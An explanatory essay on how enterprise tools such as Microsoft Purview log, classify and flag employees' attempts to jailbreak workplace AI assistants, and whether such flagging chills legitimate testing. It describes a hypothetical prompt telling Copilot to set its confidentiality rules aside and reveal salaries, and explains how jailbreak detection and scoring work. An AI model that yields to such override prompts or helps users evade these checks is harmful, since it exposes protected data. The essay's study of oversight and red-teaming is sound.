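# Does monitoring employees for attempts to probe AI safety limits deter legitimate testing, research and creative work?

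## How an employee's attempt to test an AI system's limits is detected and flagged

Many employers now give their staff an AI assistant that can search the company's files, mail and chats. The assistant has rules that require it to refuse certain requests and keep certain information from certain people. Employers can also buy software that detects attempts to get the assistant past those rules and attaches a *flag* to the person responsible. A flag is a record that links a suspected violation to a user, by name or under a pseudonym, and that may lead a human reviewer to look into it. Employers buy this software because an employee who talks an assistant out of its rules may be after data they have no right to. But people also test the limits of AI systems to find faults, to study how the systems behave or to write about them, and flagging may deter those people too. This is called a *chilling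 effect*, in which people give up lawful or permitted conduct because they fear that someone will watch, misjudge or punish them.

Suppose a marketing employee works at a company that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. A colleague tells her that Copilot will reveal the directors' salaries to anyone who pushes, so she types a prompt telling it to set its confidentiality rules aside and list them. Copilot declines, and she goes back to work and forgets about it.

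*Probing* is trying inputs on an AI system to find out what it will refuse, allow or get wrong, whatever the motive. Her prompt was also an attempted *jailbreak*, an input meant to make an AI system do what its rules forbid. If the company had asked her to try it, the same act would have counted as *red-teaming*, in which people act as adversaries to deliberately test a system for failures, usually with permission. Because nobody had asked her, it was *informal probing*, the kind that ordinary users and employees do without an assignment or authorization.

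### Two watchers

The *provider*, the company that runs the AI model (Microsoft in this case; in others, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google), can notice what she did. So can her employer, which pays for the service.

Providers screen prompts mainly to stop people misusing the model. They usually use a *classifier*, a program that sorts inputs into categories, in this case permitted and suspicious. Microsoft offers one called Prompt Shields, which it says detects suspicious inputs in real time and blocks them before they reach the model. A provider can refuse a prompt, and its terms of use will usually let it suspend or close an account, but it can do little else and has no authority over the user's job.

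The employer, by contrast, holds the logs, knows the marketing employee's name, manager and notice period, and can discipline her. But it did not build the model and has limited control over what the model refuses.

In practice, the provider's checks and the employer's monitoring are not fully separate, because the provider also sells the employer its monitoring software. Microsoft has put Prompt Shields, the classifier that can block prompts before they reach a model, into the compliance products in its Microsoft Purview suite, which business customers use to review their own staff. One of these products, Communication Compliance, checks messages for content that breaks company policy or financial regulations. Another, Insider Risk Management, is an *insider-risk tool*, meaning software that scores employees' activity for signs of data theft, sabotage or policy violations. In *Configure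 agent-specific risk detection controls*, a training unit for administrators, Microsoft explains that Insider Risk Management looks for patterns of behavior over time, while Communication Compliance looks for problem content in single interactions.

### From prompt to flag

Detection begins with logging, which happens whether or not anyone is under suspicion. If an organization has auditing switched on, Microsoft automatically generates an audit record whenever a user interacts with Copilot. The record lists the user, the time, the application, and the files Copilot opened to answer. It can also include a true-or-false field named "JailbreakDetected" for each message. Microsoft keeps these logs for 180 days by default, though the period varies with the customer's license and settings.

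Microsoft stores the text of prompts and responses separately from the activity logs, in the user's own mailbox, where authorized staff can search for it and export it as evidence in a legal case. Microsoft warns that a security analyst who queries the logs gets only metadata, such as the time, the user and the application. The analyst has to go into Purview to read the text. So the marketing employee may already be flagged on the afternoon of her experiment, but only by a "true" beside her name in a log that nobody has opened.

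The employer decides whether the next step happens. In *Detect potentially risky generative AI interactions* (2024), a notice to administrators, Microsoft announced that it was adding the Prompt Shields classifier to Communication Compliance, starting with a preview in mid-November 2024. Customers received the classifier automatically, but it produces nothing for reviewers until an administrator sets up a policy that names the staff to cover and the people who will review the matches.

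Microsoft offers a ready-made template for Copilot with Prompt Shields already selected and the review percentage preset to 100. The preset is 10 in the templates for financial regulation and for sensitive information. Purview scans communications every hour, and Microsoft lists the detection time for Copilot prompts as one hour.

The classifier is designed to detect jailbreaks, which Microsoft calls "user prompt injection attacks" and defines as inputs that "deliberately exploit system vulnerabilities to elicit unauthorized behavior". The 2024 notice attributed them to "malicious users". Both phrases describe the user's intent, but the classifier analyzes only the text, and the salary prompt would read the same if a thief had written it.

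An employer can also review prompts without using a classifier. Microsoft suggests that customers who are new to generative AI might want to review every AI interaction for a while to learn how their people use the tools. They can do this by including all AI locations, setting the review percentage to 100 and adding no conditions, though Microsoft cautions that this may produce a very large number of messages. At a company that follows this suggestion, the employee's salary prompt goes into the same review queue as her requests for a better subject line.

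### How one prompt becomes part of a score

Up to this point the software has dealt with a message. Insider Risk Management deals with a person.

In *Insider Risk Management empowering risky AI usage visibility and security investigations*, Nathalia Borges (2024) announced Microsoft's preview of detections for risky uses of AI. Most of the announcement concerns sensitive data that employees paste into prompts or receive in answers, but it also mentions users who try to bypass restrictions. Administrators access these detections through a policy template called "Risky AI usage", which covers prompt injection attacks and access to protected materials, according to Microsoft's current overview.

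The first version covered Copilot, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and ChatGPT Enterprise. Purview now also supports the enterprise version of Anthropic's Claude and tools it identifies from browser activity, such as the public versions of ChatGPT, Google Gemini and DeepSeek. That last group accounts for a lot of *shadow AI*, which is employees' use of AI tools that their employer has not approved or cannot see. The employer must turn on usage-based billing before Purview can cover these outside tools.

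Scoring depends on indicators and triggering events. An *indicator* is a type of activity that counts toward a person's risk score, such as copying files to personal cloud storage. All indicators are off until an administrator selects them, and Microsoft includes Prompt Shields matches among the options. A policy does not score a person, even one on its list of users, until a *triggering event* occurs for them. The standard example is the arrival of a resignation date from the personnel system.

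In *Use Generative AI app activities as policy triggers* (2025), Microsoft told administrators that they could now configure "Risky AI usage" policies to treat a person's activity in AI tools as the triggering event. General availability was due in late September of that year. The activity still counts toward the score, so a single prompt can both cause the software to start scoring someone and be the first item in the score. This happens only if an administrator chooses that configuration. Staff with the right permissions can also add a user by hand, and the dashboard then displays that user's activity for the previous 90 days.

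The context of a prompt also matters. As an optional step, Microsoft recommends connecting the AI template to the company's personnel system to detect employees who are about to leave. The salary prompt would then look more suspicious if it came from someone who had just resigned.

When the activity crosses a threshold, the software generates an alert. Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk management activities* notes that employers can raise or lower the volume of alerts. Each alert has a severity level. Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk alerts* defines high severity as activity that is serious, repetitive and strongly correlated with other significant risk factors, and low severity as activity that is minor, less frequent and uncorrelated with them.

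By that description, a single idle prompt should rank low. Someone who wanted to know whether the assistant protects salary data would vary the wording, try again the next day, and check whether a fix had held. Competent testing is therefore much more "repetitive" than an idle attempt, and a scoring system built on these definitions will probably rank a diligent tester above a casual snoop, unless something else in the record offsets the repetition.

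### Who reads the prompt, and under what name

People then review the alerts and policy matches. In Communication Compliance, the reviewer sees the full text of the message that caused the match. Microsoft's *Detect and manage risky interactions in AI apps* lists the reviewer's options: tag the item as compliant, noncompliant or questionable; notify the user; escalate the item; resolve it; mark it as misclassified; export it; or open a case for legal discovery. In Insider Risk Management, an analyst looks at a timeline of the person's activity and then, according to Microsoft, either confirms the alert and creates a case or dismisses it.

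The reviewer may not know at first whose prompt it is, because both products replace names with pseudonyms by default for several reviewing roles. In Microsoft's example, the pseudonym ANON2340 replaces John Smith's name and hides his email address, title, department and location. Microsoft also prevents the administrators who write policies from opening alerts or cases, prevents the investigators who open cases from writing policies, and records the administrators' actions in an audit log.

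These protections are real, but the employer controls most of them. Microsoft's *Manage username privacy in insider risk management* describes a setting that turns pseudonyms off and shows usernames on all current and past matches. Even with pseudonyms on, an authorized analyst can reveal a user's identity during an investigation.

Until 2026, pseudonymization also limited how much of a person's exchanges with AI investigators could see in Insider Risk Management. Microsoft's May notice, *View AI interaction messages for anonymized users* (2026), announced that analysts would be able to read the prompts and responses associated with risk indicators while the user stayed pseudonymous. Microsoft's product roadmap listed the feature as launched by June 16 (*Viewing AI interaction messages for anonymized users in IRM*, 2026). Unlike the indicators and triggers, the feature is on by default, but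 it applies only where the employer already runs an insider-risk policy that picks up AI activity.

Windows Report's *Microsoft To Let IT Admins Monitor Risky AI Prompts in Purview* reports that prompts and responses may appear in plaintext. Microsoft's notice does not use the word "plaintext", but it also describes an analyst reading what an employee typed.

Letting an analyst read the actual exchange could help or hurt the marketing employee. The analyst can see that she asked once, got a refusal and returned to her newsletter, which a numerical score doesn't show. But the exchange may also reveal who she is. People mention their projects, clients and colleagues in prompts, and in a company of two hundred, a reference to the spring newsletter would identify her almost as well as her name. Microsoft's notice lists the change as having no impact to users, which is true only of what they see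 on their screens.

### What can happen to the employee

Purview can restrict users automatically through an optional feature called Adaptive Protection. The feature assigns users a risk level, and detections from the "Risky AI usage" template count toward that level. Microsoft says the levels update continuously and automatically, and the restrictions change with them. Depending on what administrators have configured, a user may get a warning, a block they can override, or a full block. Borges gives the example of a policy that automatically bars high-risk users from Copilot. Microsoft's *Insider Risk condition in Conditional Access is GA* describes the broadest restriction, which blocks elevated-risk users from all Microsoft 365 applications and requires an additional license.

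This arrangement doesn't require a company to have someone read the prompt before a restriction takes effect, so an employee could lose access to Copilot because of a pattern no one has reviewed. How often employers configure it this way is unknown, and it would be odd to restrict access over a single low-severity event.

Other consequences come through a case. Microsoft's *Take action on insider risk alerts through cases* lists three actions an investigator can take: resolve the case, send the employee an email notice, or escalate to a data or employee investigation. The company then follows its own disciplinary procedure, within the limits of workplace law, which vary by country.

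Sam Illingworth wrote in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, in his newsletter *Slow AI* on September 30, 2026, that no employer had been shown to have read what an employee typed into an enterprise AI tool and disciplined them for the contents. He expects such a case to come.

Illingworth's closest comparison is a case at the British telecoms company BT. After a single report of misuse at a contact center in Dundee, BT reviewed three months of Microsoft Teams messages and dismissed two employees for gross misconduct. Both won claims for unfair dismissal and received £26,396 and £31,553. The employment judge found that the managers "had approached matters with a completely closed mind". Illingworth points out that the employees had to wait a year to be vindicated, and that the company had still read the messages.

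The BT messages had nothing to do with testing an AI system, so the case shows little beyond how employers can behave once they have a searchable archive. One complaint opened three months of conversation to review, and a flagged prompt could do the same.

Illingworth found no documented case, which is decent evidence that dismissals over AI prompts were rare or absent up to the autumn of 2026. It is almost no evidence about milder consequences, which may be the ones employees have most reason to expect. Employers do not publish their warnings, and a disciplinary matter normally becomes public only when the employee takes it to a court or tribunal. Employees do that much more often over dismissals than over an awkward talk with a manager, a bad review or a contract that the company lets lapse.

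### One prompt, four motives

The marketing employee was curious. Suppose that three colleagues at the same company type the identical prompt in the same week.

One employee is leaving for a competitor and wants the salary list so that he can poach staff. Another works in accounts and suspects that the new AI assistant has access to files it shouldn't. She wants to find out before someone with bad intentions does, and plans to tell the IT department. The third writes scripts for the company's security training videos. He is writing a scene in which a character tries to coax secrets out of a chatbot, and he wants the chatbot's lines to sound realistic.

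All four leave the same text, so a classifier that works consistently will treat them alike. The differences between them are outside the prompt, in the resignation date, the files copied to a personal drive, the email to IT and the half-finished script. Microsoft designed Insider Risk Management to detect the first two, but it has no comparable signal for good intentions. The accountant's email to IT helps her only if a reviewer happens to find it or thinks to ask.

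Microsoft's categories make this harder. Borges presents the AI detections as a defense against "inadvertent, negligent, or malicious insiders". The accountant typed her prompt on purpose and with some care, which leaves a reviewer with only "malicious". The tags in Communication Compliance have a similar gap. A reviewer can mark an item as misclassified, but the accountant's prompt was a jailbreak attempt, so the classifier was right. "Compliant" may be the fairest label available if company policy allows staff to test the assistant, but many policies will not mention such testing.

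A *false positive*, in this setting, is a flag on someone who did nothing the rule was meant to catch. The four colleagues' cases show two ways this can happen. Classifiers sometimes label innocent text as an attack, and they can also correctly identify an attack by someone who is no threat. Better classifiers would reduce the first kind of error, but even a perfect one would flag the accountant's prompt every time.

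Whether monitoring deters an employee depends on what she knows about it. The marketing employee saw only a polite refusal and doesn't know that her prompt was logged and scored, so she has no reason to change her behavior. The accountant has read in the technology news that investigators can now open flagged prompts, but she doesn't know which Purview settings her employer has turned on. She can't easily find out without drawing the attention she is worried about, so she may decide to leave the salary files to someone else.

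## Three views on flagging people who test AI limits

If the accountant had been snooping, her employer's security team would have wanted her to leave the salary files alone. Given her actual reasons, the company lost a useful check. Defenders of flagging consider that loss small compared with the benefit of stopping the colleague who is about to join a competitor. Critics object that nobody will now report a fault in the assistant. Others think the company could keep monitoring and tell her that she may run her test.

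Hardly anyone has argued directly about a case like hers. Security companies write mostly about employees who leak data, and the critics mostly about outside researchers whom AI companies have banned. Both sets of arguments apply to an employee who tests the assistant at work, but some parts apply better than others.

### The case for flagging

A successful jailbreak is more valuable to a thief when the assistant has access to more data. A jailbroken public chatbot produces text it should not have produced, but a workplace assistant may reveal the company's salary list because it can open the file. Microsoft now has assistants in more sensitive places than Word and Outlook. Borges (2025), in *Mitigating insider risks in the age of AI*, announced detections of risky use for Copilot for Fabric, which companies use to analyze their data, and for Security Copilot, which their security teams use.

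Borges supports the case with a 2024 Microsoft survey in which 80% of business leaders called data leakage a top concern and 84% of organizations wanted more confidence in managing the data that goes into AI applications. Microsoft sells the remedy, and these figures measure concern about data, not how many employees try to break an assistant's rules.

Defenders of flagging can agree with the critics that nobody can read intent from a single prompt and still think flagging is justified. The thief's salary prompt looks just like the accountant's, so a security team has to keep both until it has other information to distinguish them. Borges argues that analysts need this kind of context to understand what a user intended. For this reason, Microsoft was making users' insider-risk history visible to the analysts who investigate security incidents, even for users who had never triggered an insider-risk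 policy. On this reasoning, a security team can flag a prompt for another look without accusing the user.

That works only if someone looks again. According to Borges's figures, organizations get an average of 66 data-security alerts a day and have time to review 63% of them, which leaves about 24 a day that nobody reviews. The accountant's flag could be one of those, neither cleared nor pursued. Microsoft's answer is an AI agent that ranks alerts by their content and "potential intent". A program would then make the first guess about the accountant's intent, which her prompt doesn't reveal.

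Defenders also argue that early signs matter, and the best documented example comes from an AI provider. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a ChatGPT user whom the company linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The plan involved fake social media accounts and complaints to politicians from invented foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI's investigators found a hashtag from the status report on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, and the company banned the account.

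So the refusal did not stop the campaign. The investigators could work out what happened because they could link the refused request and the later report to the same user. An employer that discards every blocked prompt could not make that link.

The example is a limited argument for monitoring employees, because OpenAI's report is about scammers and covert propagandists, none of whom was testing an employer's assistant. Much of the misuse also did not resemble probing. A network in Cambodia that ran a fake dating agency for Indonesian men used ChatGPT to write advertisements, translate messages and analyze its accounts. A few users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". A detector built to catch jailbreaks would probably have missed most of this. OpenAI makes a good case for investigating misuse, but a weaker one for flagging people who test a model's limits.

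The last argument for flagging is that employees who know the company records attempts to probe AI limits have a reason not to make one, which is what the company wants. Critics accept that AI providers have the same aim. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, say that AI companies intend their terms of service as "a deterrent against malicious actors". They also note that red teams in security work traditionally have authorization, and a defender of flagging can build on that. The accountant could ask IT for permission, or ask IT to run the test. If flagging discourages only tests that people should have cleared beforehand, the company loses very little.

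### The case that flagging deters the wrong people

Longpre and colleagues, a group of 23 that includes AI researchers and legal scholars, argue that people outside the AI companies who test publicly available models find faults that the companies' own teams miss. But a tester often has to make a model do what its rules forbid, and in early 2024 the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of this work. A company that noticed could close the tester's account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal, and it might sue.

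Losing an account can be serious because researchers often need the same account for the rest of their work. In a shorter version of the argument, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, members of the group say this risk may deter researchers even without any legal threat. They worry that malicious users will keep exploiting weaknesses that honest testers have become afraid to investigate.

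The group's evidence for this is testimony from informal talks among themselves and with colleagues. They report that many researchers wait to see what happens to whoever goes first, then keep their own methods close to that precedent. Some share their findings only with a few close contacts. The group also sees an incentive to choose tamer subjects, such as a model's text instead of its images.

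To the group's knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended the accounts of people doing public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The group withholds most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, but it does describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors. He investigated what he and the scientist Gary Marcus called Midjourney's "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended his account repeatedly, without warning, explanation or refunds. The group says the cost of such suspensions quickly reaches hundreds of dollars.

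Southen's case is good evidence that a company punished a tester, but he carried on and published, so it does little to show deterrence. People who were deterred are much harder to find, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out anyone who decided against doing safety research. The true effect could therefore be larger than their testimony suggests. It could also be smaller, because the group had a proposal to promote and was talking mostly to people in the same position. The group itself describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

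In the group's experience, most independent testing was done on OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama models. The group says Llama is popular because anyone can download it and test it on their own computer without losing an account. This suggests that some deterred testers switched models instead of giving up, although Llama would attract researchers anyway because a downloadable model lets them examine its inner workings.

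The accountant can't switch to another system, because she wants to know whether her own company's assistant exposes the company's salary files. She also has more to lose than an account, because her employer decides her pay and her future there. But she can walk over to the IT department and ask, whereas Longpre and colleagues describe outside researchers who applied to companies' access programs and never heard back.

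### Why a well-meaning employee might hold back

The testimony suggests that some people hold back, but the right remedy depends on why they do. In *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), Jonathon Penney, a law professor at York University, compares three explanations. He rejects two as inadequate and proposes the third himself, which he developed in his 2025 book *Chilling Effects*. To see how the explanations differ, suppose that the accountant's company has an AI policy that forbids "misuse" but does not mention testing.

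The oldest explanation is fear of legal punishment. Frederick Schauer, a scholar of free-speech law, set it out in 1978. He described a person who believes her conduct is lawful but knows that courts make mistakes, that vague laws make mistakes more likely, and that even a successful defense is expensive. She weighs the risk and avoids the conduct. The US Supreme Court had raised the same concern in 1964, when it wrote that a harsh libel rule would make critics of officials "steer far wider of the unlawful zone".

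At work, the risk is discipline rather than prosecution. The accountant is fairly sure that a sensible manager would thank her for testing the assistant. Suppose she sees a one-in-fifty chance that an unreasonable manager would give her a formal warning, which she considers as bad as losing two months' pay. The expected cost of her test is then a little under one day's pay. That is small, but she has almost nothing to gain, because if she finds that the assistant is leaking salary data, the company benefits and she only gets thanked. If this explanation is right, the remedy is a clear rule that staff may test the assistant, and managers who can be relied on to follow it.

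Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar, extended the theory in 2006 and 2007 to fears about privacy. People may hold back because someone is collecting information that could later embarrass them, leak, or put them on a list of suspicious people. The accountant could be certain that nobody will discipline her and still dislike having a risk score that she can't see but a future manager might see. Permission to test would not fully reassure her. She would want the company to collect less data, delete it sooner and make it harder to identify the people behind the pseudonyms.

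Penney thinks people calculate less than both theories assume. He argues that people often don't know the law, and he cites a review that found the deterrent effects of criminal punishment to be "modest to negligible". In his own research, visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Fear of punishment can't easily explain that drop, since reading the articles was legal.

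His own explanation is pressure to conform. People who are unsure how to act and think someone may be watching tend to do what they believe others would do. Kaminski and Witnov (2015) had already drawn a similar conclusion from social psychology in *The Conforming Effect*, writing that surveillance makes people follow what they take to be the group's norms "even when they are unaware that they are conforming".

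On this account, the accountant never works out her risk. She notices that nobody else in her department tries to catch the assistant out, and comes to see testing it as something accounts people don't do. Penney stresses that chilled people also replace the conduct they give up with something safer, so the accountant may stick to asking for help with spreadsheet formulas. If asked in a survey whether monitoring had put her off, she might honestly answer no. Seeing a colleague test the assistant and get thanked for it would probably encourage her more than a new paragraph in the AI policy would.

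Penney's criticism of deterrence theory is less convincing for a monitored office than for crime in general. Much of his evidence comes from criminal law, where people often expect to get away with breaking the rules or don't know them. An employer can show its rules on the login screen, detect an attempt within about an hour and call in the person responsible. In an interview, *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (Hendrix, 2026), Penney said research had weakened deterrence theory but "not fully discredited" it, and that the theory needs very specific conditions to hold. A monitored workplace may come closer to those conditions than most settings.

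If Penney is right, the defenders of flagging also have a problem, because they too assume that people weigh their risks. A thief who has already accepted another job has little reason to care what his colleagues consider normal, whereas the accountant and the marketing employee who was only curious do care. Conformity could therefore restrain both women without stopping the thief. However, Penney cites experiments in which people who felt watched lied and cheated less, so monitoring might still discourage some dishonest employees.

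### What makes a flag more or less chilling

In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, Penney names four factors that cause or strengthen a chilling effect: observation, uncertainty, personal threats, and the power and authority of whoever is behind the threat. He argues that the effects build on one another. A workplace flag can involve all four when the employer logs the prompt, the policy is unclear, the record identifies a particular employee, and the employer controls that employee's livelihood.

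Chen (2026) writes in *Book review*, an assessment of Penney's book, that personal threats matter most. If so, a flag on a named employee would have a stronger chilling effect than a general notice that the company logs AI use. Pseudonyms should soften the effect, provided employees know about and trust them.

Penney didn't develop these ideas to explain flags on AI prompts, and his examples are often much harsher. In one, dozens of New York police officers surrounded a protester's apartment. An email from the compliance department is milder, and an employer can't use his theory to estimate how many of its accountants such an email would put off. Chen also criticizes the book for focusing heavily on American cases.

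Karen Levy, who studies workplace surveillance at Cornell University, describes a closer parallel in *Chilling Effects and Unequal Subjects* (2022), a reply to Penney's article that draws on her research with long-haul truck drivers. Since 2017, US federal rules have required these drivers to carry electronic devices that log their driving hours. Inspectors can check the logs at the roadside or at a weigh station, but the devices don't automatically send the logs to law enforcement. However, they commonly send the driver's location, speed and fuel use to the employer, and some of this data later reaches insurers.

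Many drivers told Levy they thought the authorities were receiving a constant stream of data about them. They were wrong, but she considers the mistake understandable because one device does so many jobs. She attributes the chilling effect to ambiguity about who is tracking what, and when. Copilot users face similar ambiguity, since Microsoft and their employer can both detect a prompt and users can't see the employer's settings. Even an employer that monitors very little could have a chilling effect on its staff if it doesn't tell them how little it monitors.

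Levy also found that while some drivers fell silent, others tampered with the devices or left the industry. She adds that conforming does not protect everyone equally, since some people may draw suspicion for their race, a disability or a criminal record even when they behave exactly like their colleagues. Insider-risk software that treats a resignation as a warning sign creates a similar problem for people who are leaving.

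### Monitoring with protection for authorized testing

Levy points out that people can change what counts as normal by acting together. If the accountant's whole department tested the assistant on an afternoon the company had set aside for that purpose, her salary prompt would no longer stand out, and she would know it was allowed.

That afternoon is a small example of the third position. The company keeps monitoring and enforcing its rules, but it promises not to punish people whose testing meets conditions it has announced in advance. This promise is called a *safe harbor*. Longpre and colleagues hold this position. They say the companies' rules discourage good research, but they want the companies to keep acting against misuse. They think a safe harbor would not protect malicious users, because it would cover only testers who had obeyed the law and followed the rules for reporting faults.

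A company could authorize particular people, such as approved testers, or it could authorize anyone who follows certain rules of behavior. The accountant wouldn't be on a list of testers, but she would qualify under rules of behavior if she stopped as soon as a salary appeared and reported it straight away. The marketing employee, who was just curious and didn't plan to report anything, would probably not qualify either way.

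Defenders of flagging can object that a thief will also claim to have been testing. Longpre and colleagues concede that telling legitimate researchers from malicious users is the main difficulty in protecting accounts, though they think independent reviewers could do it. An employer can tell them apart more easily because it knows who its staff are and can talk to them. Informal probing often begins with a passing suspicion, and critics of flagging worry that people may not bother if they must fill in a form first.

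### What the disagreement turns on

Someone can defend flagging and still accept that it deters some useful testing. Penney quotes Schauer's distinction between "benign deterrence", which discourages conduct the law means to stop, and "invidious chilling", which discourages conduct it means to protect. Flagging may do both, and a defender can ask whether the useful tests it prevents are worth more than the harm it prevents. Penney, too, accepts that some chilling effects are good. An employer could also claim that flagging prevents another chilling effect, because staff may stop putting anything candid in writing if they think colleagues can coax personnel records out of the assistant.

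In a hypothetical company, two employees would use the assistant to steal data and fifty would test it for good reasons. Flagging deters one of the thieves and twenty-five of the testers. Each theft or unnoticed serious fault would cost the company $100,000. If one test in fifty finds such a fault, the lost tests cost $50,000 on average and flagging is worth having, leaving aside the expense of running the system and the harm of treating innocent people as suspects. If one test in ten finds a fault, the lost tests cost $250,000 and flagging does more harm than good. But if offering a protected way to test brings back twenty of the deterred testers, the loss falls to $50,000 and flagging is worth having again.

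People who disagree about flagging would fill in these numbers differently, starting with how many people monitoring deters. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed claims about the chilling effect of government surveillance as "too speculative", while Penney believes later research has settled that such effects exist. Even if he is right, the effect may be much weaker, or stronger, among people who fear their manager than among people who fear their government.

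They also disagree about who gets flagged. A company loses little by flagging everyone who attempts a jailbreak at work if almost all of them mean harm, but if most are curious or trying to help, its security team will spend much of its time on people like the accountant. The value of the tests that flagging deters is just as uncertain, because informal probing might regularly reveal faults that official testers miss or might mostly find ones they already know about.

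The compromise depends on whether protected channels can replace the testing that flagging discourages. An approved program would suit people who already see themselves as testers. But the accountant has only a suspicion and fifteen free minutes. Her workplace policy doesn't mention testing, and she may never find out that the program exists.

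## Whether being watched changes what people search for and say

The accountant who decides to leave the salary files alone leaves no record of her decision, so her employer can't count the tests that employees decide not to run. Such effects are easier to study outside the workplace, because websites and search engines keep totals of what people read and look up. Those totals may fall when people learn they are being watched. Marthews and Tucker (2017), in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, note that the internet has made surveillance more pervasive but also much easier to study.

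### Wikipedia and Google after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The first stories described how the agency collected phone records and obtained data from large internet companies. By 2014, 87% of American adults had heard something about this kind of surveillance, according to a Pew survey that Penney cites. This gave researchers a rare opportunity, because the surveillance had been going on for years and only the public's knowledge of it changed that month.

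Penney's 2016 study of Wikipedia is the best known of those that followed. Governments had defended the surveillance as a way to stop terrorism, so he expected nervous readers to avoid that subject first. He found the 48 Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism terms, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", on a list of keywords the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. He then counted the articles' monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, which totaled more than 81 million.

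Penney also had 415 internet users rate the topics. Asked how likely they would be to avoid a topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online, they averaged 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Penney considers that figure noteworthy, though it is below the midpoint of the scale.

The 48 articles together averaged about 2.78 million views a month before the disclosures and 2.25 million afterwards, a fall of 19%. A comparison of averages can mislead if views were already rising or falling, so Penney also fitted one straight line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after. Statisticians call this an interrupted time series, and the equation is short:

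views = b0 + b1 × (month number) + b2 × (1 after June 2013, otherwise 0) + b3 × (months since June 2013) + error

Here b0 is the starting level, b1 is the monthly growth before the disclosures, b2 is the sudden change when they appeared, and b3 is the change in monthly growth afterwards. Penney estimated b2 as a drop of 995,085 views, about a third of the total for May 2013.

The entry on Hamas had a large influence on these results. It usually drew about 72,000 views a month, but drew 928,533 in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, when Israel was fighting the group in Gaza. Without that article, the sudden drop shrinks to just under 25%, but a lasting decline appears. Views of the other 47 articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month before June 2013 and fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards. With the Hamas article included, Penney found no significant change in the trend. The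 evidence for a lasting effect therefore depends on excluding that article, although he had a good reason to do so.

In an early version of a similar study of Google searches, Marthews and Tucker found that searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by about 5%. Tucker had seen many reasons to expect no effect, she said in a note published by Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. Some coverage claimed that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, which StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called "a wild exaggeration". Searches for words that might interest the government had dipped slightly, while searches in general had kept growing.

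The 2017 version, *Government surveillance and internet search behavior*, covers 41 countries and 523,340 observations. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes its result as a significant fall in searches for terms that were personally sensitive or sensitive in relation to the government.

### What a before-and-after comparison can show

A researcher who compares the months before and after an event can show that behavior changed and roughly when. To show that the event caused the change, she also has to rule out other possible causes from around the same time.

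Other factors may have reduced Wikipedia views around June 2013. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15% that month. Many students stop writing essays in June, and Penney's data include only one earlier June for comparison. People who looked up terrorism after the Boston Marathon bombing in April would probably have lost interest by summer even without Snowden's disclosures.

Penney subtracts the general dip, which leaves a drop of about 10% for the terrorism articles. He also compares them with articles that should not have worried anyone. Views of articles on infrastructure, such as "Bridge", fell by only 2%, and he found no significant drop for the most popular articles on the site. The infrastructure result counts against the holiday explanation, because students being away should have reduced views of those articles too, but it doesn't rule out the bombing as an explanation.

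The most closely matched comparison is with articles on domestic security agencies, and the result depends on which analysis is used. In one, the security articles fell by 19% and the 30 most sensitive terrorism articles by 26%, a small difference. When Penney corrected for similarity between neighboring months, the drops were 7% and 25%. He stresses that neither drop in the security articles was statistically significant, but with so few months of data, a real drop could easily fail to reach significance.

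The argument later moved to court, where the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, was suing over NSA surveillance. Penney considered his results important for the case, according to The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017), and he submitted an analysis as an expert. The opposing expert, Salzberg, called Penney's method "deeply flawed, inappropriate, and likely biased" in *Salzberg Declaration*. In *Second Salzberg Declaration* (2019), he said that he had no general objection to interrupted time series, only to Penney's particular methods and data. The dispute was partly about adding many articles into one total, and the Hamas entry shows why that matters. Each expert was giving evidence for one side of the lawsuit, so neither was neutral.

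Other data make it more likely that the disclosures changed people's behavior. Festic and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Rosso and colleagues, who found that traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises more privacy than Google, rose sharply from June 2013. The Boston bombing would not explain that rise. A second event also fits the pattern. *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2026) cites later work by Penney and others, which found that views of Wikipedia articles related to period-tracking apps fell after the US Supreme Court's 2022 abortion decision.

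But the DuckDuckGo result also suggests that some people moved their searches instead of giving them up. Penney lists this as a weakness of the Google study, along with the lack of a true control group and data that ended in December 2013. He also reports that Sören Preibusch, who studied Bing searches and use of the privacy browser Tor, found that behavior changed immediately after the disclosures but that the new habits "faded quickly". The news probably put some readers off sensitive topics for a while, but how many, and for how long, is much less certain.

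### A randomized test in Switzerland

Researchers can avoid the problem of coinciding events by randomly choosing who is reminded of surveillance and when. Festic and colleagues did this in September and October 2023 with 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland, a sample that matched the online population there in age, gender and education. They studied *dataveillance*, in which companies and governments automatically and continuously collect and analyze people's digital traces.

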